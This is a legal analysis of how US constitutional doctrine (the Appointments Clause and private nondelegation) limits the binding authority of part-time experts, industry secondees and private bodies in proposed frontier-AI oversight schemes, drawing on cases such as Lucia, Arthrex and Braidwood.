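# Constitutional limits on staffing AI oversight with part-time industry experts

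## Who would oversee frontier AI, and which constitutional rules apply

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, and during 2026 the White House, members of Congress and the companies themselves all proposed ways to check them. Many of these plans rely on people who are not ordinary civil servants: outside experts on short contracts, engineers on loan from AI companies, and private firms that test or certify models. American constitutional law limits how much such people may decide, mainly through two bodies of law. The Appointments Clause (Article II, section 2, clause 2) sets out how federal officers get their posts. The private nondelegation doctrine, which judges developed from several parts of the Constitution, restricts the federal power that a private body may hold.

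Suppose a panel of nine part-time experts, four of them paid by AI companies, votes that a company may not release its new model. If the panel reports to the Secretary of Commerce, who is free to reject its view, the vote is advice, and the company is bound only if the Secretary signs an order. If a statute makes the vote itself final, the members exercise federal power, and the company can challenge in court how they were appointed and who could have overruled them. A court can set aside the decision over a constitutional defect in either, even if the experts judged the model soundly.

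### The people at issue

Advisers are the most familiar group. Agencies usually bring in these outside experts as special government employees, who work for the government at most 130 days a year. The advisers serve without presidential nomination or Senate confirmation. Most keep another job, which in this field may well be with an AI developer.

A secondee works for a public body while a company still employs him or expects to take him back. Private regulators borrow staff in the same way. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, an article in Lawfare, Thomas (2026) proposes that AI companies lend engineers to the committees that draft safety rules, so that the drafters keep up with current practice in the labs.

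Oversight can also involve private organizations. Some write technical standards, and others certify that companies meet them. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a federal agency's supervision.

Overseers want all of these people largely because the relevant skill is mostly inside the companies and is expensive to hire. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as the benchmark pay for a high-quality AI engineer, and he doubts that Congress will ever let civil servants earn that. He grants that Congress could in theory free a government regulator from ordinary pay scales and fund it from industry fees, but says that in practice it has given that combination of freedoms to SROs and never to an agency that regulates directly.

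### Testing by CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, has no statute of its own. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. For now, CAISI exists at the executive branch's discretion, and a later Secretary of Commerce could reshape it without asking Congress.

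President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up the federal testing program without naming CAISI. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The officials in charge must consult the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency within the Commerce Department. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

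So a CAISI tester, part-time or not, cannot bind anyone under this order. When the government held models back in 2026, it used other means. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations had ended both restrictions by the end of July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) nonetheless describes the administration's current approach as amounting to approval before release. If test results inform such decisions, their constitutionality depends mainly on which official signs them and whether that official actually makes the decision.

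On September 29 the President and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord, which added a second voluntary layer of oversight. On December 3 the companies agreed with the White House task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, that each would hire an external safety auditor by December 31. A company that misses the date faces no penalty (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors will be private parties paid by the companies and will have no federal power, so neither the Appointments Clause nor the private nondelegation doctrine restricts them much. That would change if a federal license or penalty came to depend on their reports.

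### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9925. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require each "very large" developer to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether AI developers adequately control catastrophic risk. A developer is "very large" if, over three years, it takes in more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI development.

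Under the July text, expert panels would advise on which IVOs should receive or lose a license, and an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide. The IVOs would assess developers and report their findings. Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model, and the text explicitly states that the Secretary does not need the Under Secretary's concurrence. The nine experts in the example therefore could not stop a release, because they would vote only on the fitness of the firms that assess developers.

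Trahan has since put out a revised version of the bill, and Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that Obernolte was not formally on it, although the two were still talking. Two rival proposals appeared the same week. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before any advanced model's release and would also rely on IVOs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. That draft would turn CAISI from a testing unit into a regulator, so the legal status of the people who run it would matter much more than it does today.

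All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None has become law. Any bill still pending when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the American securities industry's self-regulatory organization (SRO). It writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas proposed an AI equivalent in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in its own policy framework in June, calling it FARO. In July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis published an essay calling for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and he told Axios that he wanted it operating before the end of the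 year. According to Thomas, Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, that the regulator would report to the SEC, and that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan.

No statute has followed since the end of July. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three December bills would create an SRO. The accord that the companies signed in September is much looser than an SRO, since each company picks its own auditor. Thomas thinks legislation is essential to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. In the meantime, he suggests, the President could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary forerunner.

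Of these arrangements, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) comes closest to giving the experts' vote the force of law, because its rules legally bind its members. In Thomas's design, a model would have to pass the SRO's safety evaluations before anyone could deploy it. He also sees a political advantage. The President can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board that the President cannot dismiss may be the only place left for regulators with some independence. But that independence from the President is also the first thing a challenger will point to.

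### The Appointments Clause

Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates and, "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", appoints ambassadors, Supreme Court judges and "all other Officers of the United States" whose posts Congress establishes by law, unless the Constitution itself provides another method. Congress may relax this procedure only for "inferior Officers", by letting the President appoint them without Senate approval or by giving the appointment power to the courts or the heads of departments. No one else can appoint a federal officer, including trade associations, advisory committees and companies that lend their staff.

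Principal officers need nomination and confirmation. Inferior officers work under the supervision of principal officers, and a department head may appoint them if Congress agrees. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce alone appoint its Under Secretary, which is constitutional only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

The Appointments Clause covers officers, and most people who work for the government are not officers. Victoria Killion's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the Supreme Court's test, under which an officer holds "a continuing position established by law" and exercises "significant authority" under federal law. That test is hard to apply to someone who works thirty days a year, but short hours do not settle the question. The Clause is meant to ensure that the people who carry out the law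 answer to elected officials, who in turn answer to voters, and that the public can tell who made a bad appointment.

### The private nondelegation doctrine

The federal government may not give a private person or body governmental authority that no agency supervises. A private body may help exercise federal power only if it is subordinate to an agency that keeps the authority to decide.

Courts base this rule on more than one part of the Constitution. Article I gives the federal legislative power to Congress, so a trade group cannot make binding federal rules on its own. Article II gives the executive power to the President, which is why judges object when a private body investigates and punishes people under federal law without an official in charge. The Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment is the basis for a separate objection about fairness. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936),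 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with mine workers, set wages and hours for smaller firms. The Justices objected that businesses were regulating their own competitors.

Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a scheme in which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, disapprove or modify them. Lawyers call an accountable official's power to do those things final review. It is the most common reason courts uphold a private role, though how much review is enough remains in dispute. Federal appeals courts have split over the private body that enforces the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, and as of September 8, 2026, parties from both cases were asking the Supreme Court to step in.

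### Which rule governs whom

| Group | Main rule | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time advisers in an agency | Appointments Clause | Do they hold a continuing post with significant authority, or only give advice? |
| Company staff on loan to an agency | Appointments Clause; due process if they judge their employer's rivals | The same question about the post. The company salary bears mainly on fairness. |
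| Company staff on loan to a private regulator | Private nondelegation doctrine, as it applies to the regulator | Does an agency control what the regulator does? |
| Standards groups, IVOs and SROs | Private nondelegation doctrine; due process if members police competitors | Can an agency approve, change or reject the result? |

The table treats each body's public or private status as settled, but a court may want to decide that first. A statutory declaration that a corporation is not a federal agency does not decide the matter. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by statute to serve governmental objectives and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Court reached the same result in 2015 for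 separation-of-powers purposes, also weighing the political branches' control over Amtrak's mission, daily operations and budget.

Close federal control helps to show that a private AI regulator is subordinate to the government. But enough control may persuade a court that the regulator is not private at all, in which case its directors may be improperly appointed officers. Thomas's SRO would probably count as private, because the government would have no permanent power to appoint its board. Member companies would elect the industry governors, and the sitting board would approve new independent governors, subject to a veto by the supervising agency.

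Federal control does not always make a body part of the government. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered the nonprofit company that helps run the federal subsidy for telephone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission appoints the company's board and approves its budget, but the Court still analyzed the company as a private body. The Court upheld the arrangement because the commission sets the figure that determines what carriers pay.

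## Deciding whether a part-time expert is a federal officer

A person in government is an officer if they hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority, a test that took its current form in *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018). Anyone who fails either part is an employee, whose appointment need not follow the Appointments Clause. An expert with a permanent post who only gives advice is therefore an employee, and so is one whose job ends after making a binding decision in a single case.

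### Significant authority

The phrase "significant authority" comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge to the Federal Election Commission. Members of Congress had picked several of the commissioners, so the Court had to decide which of the commission's powers required a properly appointed officer. It held that only officers could write rules, issue advisory opinions, rule on candidates' eligibility for public funds and sue violators. People who were not officers could still collect, publish and investigate information about elections, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees.

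An AI testing body's work can be divided in roughly the same way. Probing a model for dangerous capabilities and publishing the results is information work, while writing binding safety rules or suing a company is an officer's work. The comparison is imperfect because the Court relied on Congress's own power to gather information, and a Commerce Department tester works for the executive branch. But later decisions and Justice Department opinions also indicate that purely advisory or investigative work related to rules or enforcement may fall short of significant authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026).

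An official can have significant authority without making the final decision. In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), the chief judge of the US Tax Court had assigned a case to a special trial judge, who could hear it and draft an opinion but could not enter the decision. The government argued that such a judge merely assisted the regular judges. The Court disagreed, because special trial judges take testimony, conduct trials, rule on the admissibility of evidence and enforce orders to produce documents, all with considerable discretion. They could also decide some other kinds of cases alone, and the Court refused to treat the same person as an officer in those cases and an employee in the rest. By the same reasoning, if a panel's members advise on forty models a year and hold a binding vote on one, the advisory work will not make them employees rather than officers.

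*Lucia* applied *Freytag* to the administrative law judges who hear SEC enforcement cases. Agency staff had chosen the judge who heard the case against Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser. The Court found that these judges were officers because they had nearly all the tools of a federal trial judge, and it ordered a new hearing. Their rulings were only "initial decisions", but they became final if the SEC declined to review them. The Congressional Research Service reads *Lucia* as suggesting that the power to issue such rulings may be enough to make someone's authority significant. A drafter of AI legislation could give an expert panel this power by accident. If a panel's finding takes effect after thirty days unless the Secretary of Commerce objects, the panel can bind a company without any official having made a decision.

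In *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a program of layoffs that an unappointed staff member had designed, because a properly appointed official had final authority over it. An engineer on a short contract may therefore design the whole test program for a frontier model, choose the prompts and draft the order for an official to sign, as long as the official is free to refuse.

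### A continuing position

In *United States v. Hartwell* (1867), the Court said that an office "embraces the ideas of tenure, duration, emolument, and duties" (emolument means pay). Later courts have weighed these features together, and a minimum number of hours is not one of them.

*United States v. Germaine* (1879) concerned a doctor charged with extortion under a law that applied only to federal officers. The Commissioner of Pensions had appointed him to examine people who drew or claimed federal pensions. The Court held that he was not a federal officer because his duties were "occasional and intermittent". He worked only when the Commissioner sent him someone to examine. He kept no public place of business and apparently took no oath, and the government paid him per examination, without a regular appropriation for the post.

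In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), importers argued that the "merchant appraiser" who helped value their goods was a federal officer who had not been properly appointed. When importers disputed the value that customs had put on their goods, the law provided for a second appraisal by a general appraiser and a merchant appraiser, a private expert in that kind of merchandise whom the customs collector picked for that one dispute. Their valuation was final and determined how much duty the importers owed. The Court rejected the claim because the merchant appraiser's position was "without tenure, duration, continuing emolument, or continuous duties".

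Neither the pension surgeon nor the merchant appraiser was an officer, but their cases support different uses of experts in AI oversight. The surgeon examined people and reported what he found, so under today's test his limited authority alone might well have kept him from being an officer. His case mostly supports using specialists on a call list whose reports go to someone else. The appraiser took part in a decision that bound a private party, so anyone who wants an outside expert to decide something about a single model will rely on *Auffmordt*.

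Some temporary posts are still offices, however. In *United States v. Eaton* (1898), the Court treated a vice consul who filled in for an absent consul as an inferior officer. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court found it "clear" that an independent counsel was an officer, even though she had a single matter to investigate and her office would end with it. Courts have never set a clear rule that separates the merchant appraiser from the independent counsel. The most obvious differences are that the counsel had an open-ended task and a prosecutor's powers, while the appraiser had only one number to settle.

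Part-time status by itself does little to show whether an expert is an officer. The federal ethics statute defines a special government employee as "an officer or employee", so the category can include officers. A position that takes two days a month can also exist for decades. Whether someone else would take over the same duties when the expert leaves matters more than the hours worked.

### The Justice Department's 2007 opinion

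The most detailed attempt to define an officer is *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007). It was written by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch. The opinion concludes that a position is a federal office if it is continuing and carries some of the government's sovereign power.

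Sovereign power, in this account, is mainly lawful power to bind private parties or the government itself for the public benefit. Examples include imposing penalties, issuing regulations, granting licenses, signing government contracts and paying out public money. The office did not count people in purely advisory posts, ordinary contractors who supply goods or services, or state officials as officers. On this reading, members of the FRONTIER Act's advisory panels would not be officers, but they probably would be if Congress gave the panels the final vote on licenses, since granting licenses is one of the listed sovereign powers.

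The 2007 opinion gives three factors for posts with an end date: whether the duties would pass to a successor, how long the post is likely to last, and whether the work is more than incidental to the government's operations. The federal appeals court in New York used the same factors in *United States v. Donziger* (2022) and found that court-appointed special prosecutors held continuing positions. Under the 2007 opinion, Congress could not turn the Attorney General into a non-officer by letting the post expire every year and renewing it.

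Under the 2007 opinion, an unpaid volunteer can be an officer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel kept that view in *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), but noted that the Supreme Court still treats a salary fixed by statute as relevant. An engineer on loan from a company could therefore be an officer even if the company pays him and the government does not.

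The two opinions differ more on how important the authority must be. In 2007 the office wrote that an officer need not have any discretion. Read literally, that could cover an inspector who applies a fixed checklist and stamps a permit. The 2025 opinion rejects such a broad reading. It explains that federal agents and junior government lawyers are not officers, even though they use coercive power or speak for the United States in court, because their superiors hold the authority and constrain how the staff use it. Expert employees at an AI regulator would not be officers either if the statute gave the power to an official and they helped that official use it.

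In *Lucia*, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued for a broader test than either opinion uses, under which anyone responsible for an ongoing statutory duty is an officer, however minor the duty. The Justice Department declined to follow them in 2025, partly because the test could force the government to appoint a large part of its workforce under the Appointments Clause. If three more Justices adopted the test, a statute directing named experts to "evaluate each covered model" could make those experts officers even if they never decide anything.

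### The litigation over Elon Musk

The lawsuits over Elon Musk's time in government concern a part-time, unconfirmed official who kept his private companies, including an AI developer. On January 20, 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. Musk took part as a special government employee. Plaintiffs say that he ran DOGE and that he ordered agencies to cancel grants and dismiss workers, and ordered one agency to close. The government has said he was an adviser.

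In Maryland, workers from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) won an injunction in March 2025. Judge Theodore Chuang reasoned that if advisers could exercise significant authority across the government and bypass its appointed officers, the Clause would become "nothing more than a technical formality", according to CBS News. An appeals court unanimously lifted the injunction the same month, but the judges disagreed about the strength of the constitutional claims. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum wrote that the evidence showed a strong likelihood that Musk had "functioned as an advisor to the president", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Lifts DOGE Limits in Musk Fight at Aid Agency*.

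The Washington, D.C. case has gone further on the legal test. Fourteen states sued in February 2025. Judge Tanya Chutkan denied an emergency order because they had not shown imminent harm, but in May she let their Appointments Clause claim proceed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New Mexico v. Musk*. The states later dropped out, leaving four nonprofit groups as plaintiffs. Her most recent decision on the claim, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *State of New Mexico v. Musk* ruling of March 23, 2026, again let it proceed.

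Judge Chutkan's treatment of the 130-day limit implies that short appointments may not keep experts outside the Appointments Clause. DOGE was to last at least 18 months, but Musk had to leave after 130 days, so someone else would have to lead it. This suggested that the job was a continuing one and not personal to him.

The government also argued that Musk could not be an officer because no law had created an office for him or given him any power. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether an officer must hold a post that a statute creates or authorizes. Chutkan rejected the argument because it would let a President avoid Senate confirmation by creating a powerful post unlawfully. She also found *Andrade* irrelevant, since the plaintiffs alleged that DOGE's head gave orders to agency officials, who carried them out.

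Her ruling has limits as a precedent. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and other judges need not follow a trial court's reasoning. The appeals court in the Maryland case had looked at early evidence about what Musk actually did, which partly explains why the two courts reached different conclusions. It is too early to say which view will prevail.

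As of the latest available reports, neither case had produced a final ruling on Musk's status. The Clearinghouse page, updated in July 2026, still listed the Washington case as ongoing. Chuang has certified the Maryland case as a class action, and one of the shared questions is whether Musk's position was "continuing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, DOGE Will Face Class Action Claims in USAID Suit*. On March 4, 2026, the appeals court voted 2–1 to temporarily block Musk's deposition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026). The Supreme Court took a DOGE case in October 2026, but it concerns a request for information, not the appointment question, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE records*.

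The dispute over unlawfully created posts matters for CAISI because no statute establishes it. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce set up an expert panel there by memo and began treating its verdicts as binding. Several lower courts have accepted a post as established by law when a regulation created it under a statute that let the agency head appoint staff. Other courts seem to want a statute that names or describes the job. The government might argue that members of a panel created by memo hold no office. But a company subject to a verdict could then challenge it on the ground that no law gave the panel power. Chutkan also allowed a claim like that to proceed.

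### Applying the test to AI oversight

The table below covers authority only. Someone whose task falls on the officer side must also hold a continuing position before the Clause applies.

| Task | Significant authority? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test | No. This is technical fact-finding. | The tester can force a company to hand over a model or decide what penalty follows from a refusal. |
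| Writing a score | Usually not, if an official decides what to do with it. | The law attaches a ban or a duty to the score, or the score becomes final when nobody reviews it. |
| Setting a threshold | Yes, if companies must obey it. This is rulemaking. | The expert only proposes a number, and an official adopts it after considering the matter. |
| Signing a certificate | Probably, if a company needs it to release a model. This resembles licensing. | The certificate is voluntary, or the signer merely records an official's decision. |
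| Blocking a release | Yes. The order binds a private company directly. | The expert recommends the order and an official makes it. |
| Issuing a subpoena | Probably, if the expert chooses whom to compel and what to demand. | An official approves and signs each subpoena. |

Scores are the hardest entry to apply in practice. A model's score on a test of biological-weapons knowledge depends on someone's judgment about how many attempts the model gets, whether to switch off its safeguards and what counts as a correct answer, even though the score can look like a measurement. If the statute sets an automatic cutoff, those choices decide whether the company may release its product. To determine whether an official is an officer, the D.C. appeals court considers how much the matter affects people, how much discretion the official has and how final the result is. On all three points, an evaluator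 working under an automatic cutoff looks much more like an officer than one who sends a report to a superior. Fixing the test protocol in advance would reduce the evaluator's discretion, though whoever fixed it might then be exercising significant authority.

The precedents don't settle whether issuing subpoenas makes an expert an officer. *Buckley* let non-officers investigate, but enforcing demands for evidence was among the powers that made the judges in *Freytag* and *Lucia* officers. A subpoena also orders a private party to do something. A cautious drafter would have an official sign subpoenas instead of the expert.

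### A standing panel that sits 60 days a year

Suppose Congress creates a nine-member panel of AI experts within the Commerce Department. Members serve three-year terms, meet 60 days a year and keep their jobs in industry or universities. Under the statute, a company may not release a covered model if the panel votes against it.

The members are almost certainly officers. They clearly have authority, since their vote can block a product launch. Their seats are continuing because the statute fixes the terms and each new member takes over the same work. That work recurs every year, even though sixty days is far below the 130-day limit.

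A company lawyer defending the arrangement would cite *Germaine* and argue that the panel, like the pension surgeon, acts only when someone sends it a case. The comparison is weak because the surgeon had no fixed term, had nothing to do between examinations, and did not decide anyone's pension. If Congress made the panel unpaid, that would probably help the government's case only slightly. The Supreme Court has already treated unpaid part-timers as officers in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), where members of a health panel made recommendations that bound insurers.

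Small changes to the statute would change the result. If the panel only recommends and the Secretary of Commerce decides, the members are employees, no matter how long they serve or how eminent they are. If the panel's vote takes effect unless the Secretary steps in within thirty days, they are probably officers, for the reason given in *Lucia*. The case is harder if the Secretary must sign every order but has never disagreed with the panel. *Andrade* favors the government there, because its test is who had final authority. A challenger would need evidence that the signature was an empty formality, and the Musk plaintiffs have survived a motion to dismiss on a similar allegation.

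### An expert engaged for a single model

Suppose the Commerce Department hires a specialist in cyberattacks for six weeks to test one unreleased model and write a report. She is not an officer, because her work is advisory and her position ends when she hands in the report.

If the law lets her make a final ruling on whether this model meets a fixed safety standard, the outcome depends on *Auffmordt*. Like the merchant appraiser in that case, she is an outside expert whom an official selected for one dispute, and she has no duties afterwards. The 2007 opinion would also support the government, because it concluded that people in non-continuing posts need no appointment under the Clause even while they temporarily exercise sovereign power. *Freytag* helps the government as well, since the Court contrasted the Tax Court's special trial judges with special masters, whom courts hire case by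 case and whose duties no statute spells out.

How far this protection would extend is much less certain. The merchant appraiser valued a shipment, while this specialist could delay a product that a company had spent billions of dollars on. In principle, the importance of the decision cannot make up for the lack of a continuing position, because the Court requires both. But *Morrison* and *Donziger* show that judges will find a continuing position in a one-matter job when the powers are significant enough and the task is open-ended. An expert who must also monitor the model after release, with power to order changes, would look more like the independent counsel than the appraiser.

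The riskiest version is a series of single engagements. If a statute required the government to appoint a new "model examiner" for six weeks for each covered model, always with the same job and powers, a company could fairly argue that Congress had created one continuing office and kept changing the person in it. The company could cite an 1823 case in which Chief Justice John Marshall looked to whether the duties continue "though the person be changed". Rehiring the same specialist for model after model is hardly safer, because her work begins to have the tenure and regular duties that the merchant appraiser lacked.

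## Appointing and supervising part-time experts who decide

An expert who counts as an officer needs a valid appointment before her vote can bind anyone. Senate confirmation is always enough, but it is slow, and a specialist who plans to work for the government two months a year may not be willing to go through it. The Secretary of Commerce can appoint the members of an AI panel alone only if they are inferior officers, which depends on how much control the Secretary has over them once they start work.

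### Principal and inferior officers

The main test comes from *Edmond v. United States* (1997), a challenge to judges on the Coast Guard's criminal appeals court. The Supreme Court held that inferior officers are those whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by officers whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed, so an officer can have a great deal of power and still be inferior. The Judge Advocate General oversaw the Coast Guard judges and could remove them at will, and a higher military court could reverse their decisions. The Court found this supervision sufficient even though military law barred the Judge Advocate General from trying to influence the result of any particular case, including by threatening removal. By the same logic, members of an AI panel can be inferior officers even if nobody may tell them how to vote on a given model.

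*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned administrative patent judges in the Commerce Department, who decide whether patents already granted are valid. The Secretary of Commerce appointed these judges, and nobody above them in the executive branch could review their rulings. The Court held, by five votes to four, that such unreviewable authority was incompatible with their appointment as inferior officers, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Arthrex Inc*. The losing side could appeal to a federal court, but that was not enough because the reviewer has to be a superior within the executive branch. The Court cured the problem by letting the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office review the rulings. The Director does not have to review every ruling but must be free to review any of them.

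Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan disagreed with that holding (Quillin and Gills 2021, *Justices scale back “unreviewable authority” of administrative patent judges*). Sotomayor and Kagan have since joined an opinion that applies it, so the rule on final review looks secure.

The patent judges kept their protection against dismissal without cause, but the Court treated them as inferior officers once the Director could review their work. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the board, which polices the firms that audit public companies, could take major enforcement actions largely independently of the SEC. The Court still held that its members were inferior officers, because the SEC could dismiss them at will. The Court has not decided whether the power to dismiss is always enough by itself. A drafter can avoid that question by giving the Secretary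 power both to review the experts' decisions and to dismiss them at will.

Some supporters of an AI regulator may want a panel whose votes no Secretary can overturn. Its nine members would then be principal officers, who need Senate confirmation. That is possible, since the Senate already confirms 14 officials at the Department of Health and Human Services besides its Secretary, as well as all 93 US attorneys. But filling each vacancy would require a nomination and a Senate vote, and companies would keep submitting models in the meantime.

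### Kennedy v. Braidwood Management

The closest existing match for an AI panel of part-time experts is the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, whose legal status the Supreme Court settled in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). Its 16 members are doctors and researchers who serve staggered four-year terms without federal pay and ordinarily meet three times a year. They review the evidence on preventive services such as cancer screening and give each service a letter grade. An A or a B means the members are at least moderately certain of a worthwhile net benefit.

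Health officials set up the Task Force in 1984 as an advisory body, and Congress wrote it into law in 1999. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover any service the Task Force grades A or B, at no cost to the patient. More than 40 services now have such a grade. The 2010 law turned the members from advisers into officers, but the director of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a unit inside the health department, went on choosing them until 2023. Congress could easily repeat this mistake with AI by attaching a ban or a duty to an advisory panel's findings without changing how its members are appointed.

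Four individuals and two businesses sued in 2020. The lead plaintiff, Braidwood Management, runs a health and wellness center with about 70 employees and did not want its insurance plan to cover some of the listed services. The government first argued that the members were outside experts, not officers. After losing, it argued on appeal that they were inferior officers who worked under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. In June 2023, while the appeal was pending, the Secretary ratified the existing appointments and reappointed the members himself.

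The appeals court still ruled for Braidwood. The 2010 law required the Task Force to be "independent" and its members to be free of political pressure "to the extent practicable". The judges did not see how a political appointee could supervise members who had that protection, so they concluded that the members were principal officers whom the Senate should have confirmed.

On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson. He found that the members were inferior officers because the Secretary could dismiss them and block their recommendations.

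No statute mentioned dismissing members of the Task Force. Under a rule dating to 1839, a department head who can appoint an officer can also remove him, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The Secretary could therefore dismiss a member for any reason, including a recommendation he disliked. The word "independent" did not change that. Kavanaugh read it mainly as a warning to members not to act for the universities, hospitals and professional associations where they work. The same reading would suit an AI panel on which some members work for developers.

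Insurers do not have to cover a newly recommended service for at least a year, which gives the Secretary time to block the recommendation. He can ask the Task Force to withdraw it, dismiss members who refuse and ask their replacements to withdraw it. Several statutes also place the Public Health Service, which houses the Task Force, under his supervision and let him issue regulations on insurance coverage. The majority concluded that these powers let him directly order that a recommendation is not "in effect". He could also adopt a regulation requiring his approval before any recommendation takes effect, as the department already does for its vaccine committee.

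Braidwood replied that the Secretary could not make the Task Force award an A or a B. The majority thought this did not matter, partly because insurers are free to do as they like when a service has neither grade. That reasoning might not apply to an AI licensing panel, because if a company needs the panel's approval to release a model, a refusal restricts the company just as a recommendation restricts an insurer. The majority also said, more broadly, that a superior need not be able to force a subordinate to act. Still, it is safer to let the Secretary grant an approval that the panel has refused.

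The government had more trouble finding a law that let the Secretary appoint Task Force members. The 1999 statute authorized the agency's director to "convene" the Task Force. The majority read this word to include choosing the members, because no other provision named anyone to choose them and the director had to ensure they had the right expertise. But the director does not head a department, so he could not appoint officers. The majority therefore relied on a 1966 plan in which President Lyndon Johnson transferred "all functions" of the Public Health Service and its officers to the Secretary. Congress ratified the plan in 1984. The majority read "all functions" to include those that Congress created later, and concluded that the director's power to choose members had passed to the Secretary.

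Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch. He argued that because the Constitution makes Senate confirmation the default, only an explicit statute can replace it. He pointed out that the President's power to "convene" Congress does not let him choose its members. He also argued that a 1966 plan could not transfer a power that Congress first created in 1999, particularly since the law authorizing Johnson's plan did not let him assign new functions. On Thomas's reading, Congress meant the Task Force to answer directly to the President.

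The dissent has the more natural reading of "convene". The majority's stronger argument is the practical one that Congress can hardly have meant to create a body with binding powers and leave open who would pick its members. Kavanaugh added that if there were any doubt, he would choose the reading that kept the appointments constitutional. Drafters should not rely on courts to resolve doubts this way. Congress could have avoided this dispute by writing "the Secretary shall appoint the members".

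### What a valid statute needs

*Braidwood* provides a reasonable checklist for any statute that lets a department head appoint part-time experts with binding power. The government won on each point, but clearer drafting would have prevented or shortened the litigation.

| What the statute needs | Why | The trouble with the Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| A department head who appoints | Congress may let only the President, a court or a department head appoint an inferior officer alone. | An official below the Secretary chose the members for 13 years after they became officers. |
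| Express words that give this power | Without them, the default is Senate confirmation. | Congress wrote "convene", and three Justices thought that this did not mean "appoint". |
| Power to remove members | People who can lose their posts have a reason to heed their superior. | Congress did not mention removal and called the members "independent", which the challengers read as job protection. |
| Time to review before a decision takes effect | The Secretary must be able to stop a decision before it binds anyone. | A year was ample, but the government had to assemble the power to block from several statutes. |

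### Who may choose the members

A bill that let the Speaker of the House fill two seats on an AI panel with decision-making power would have the same defect as the Federal Election Commission in *Buckley*, even if the appointees were excellent.

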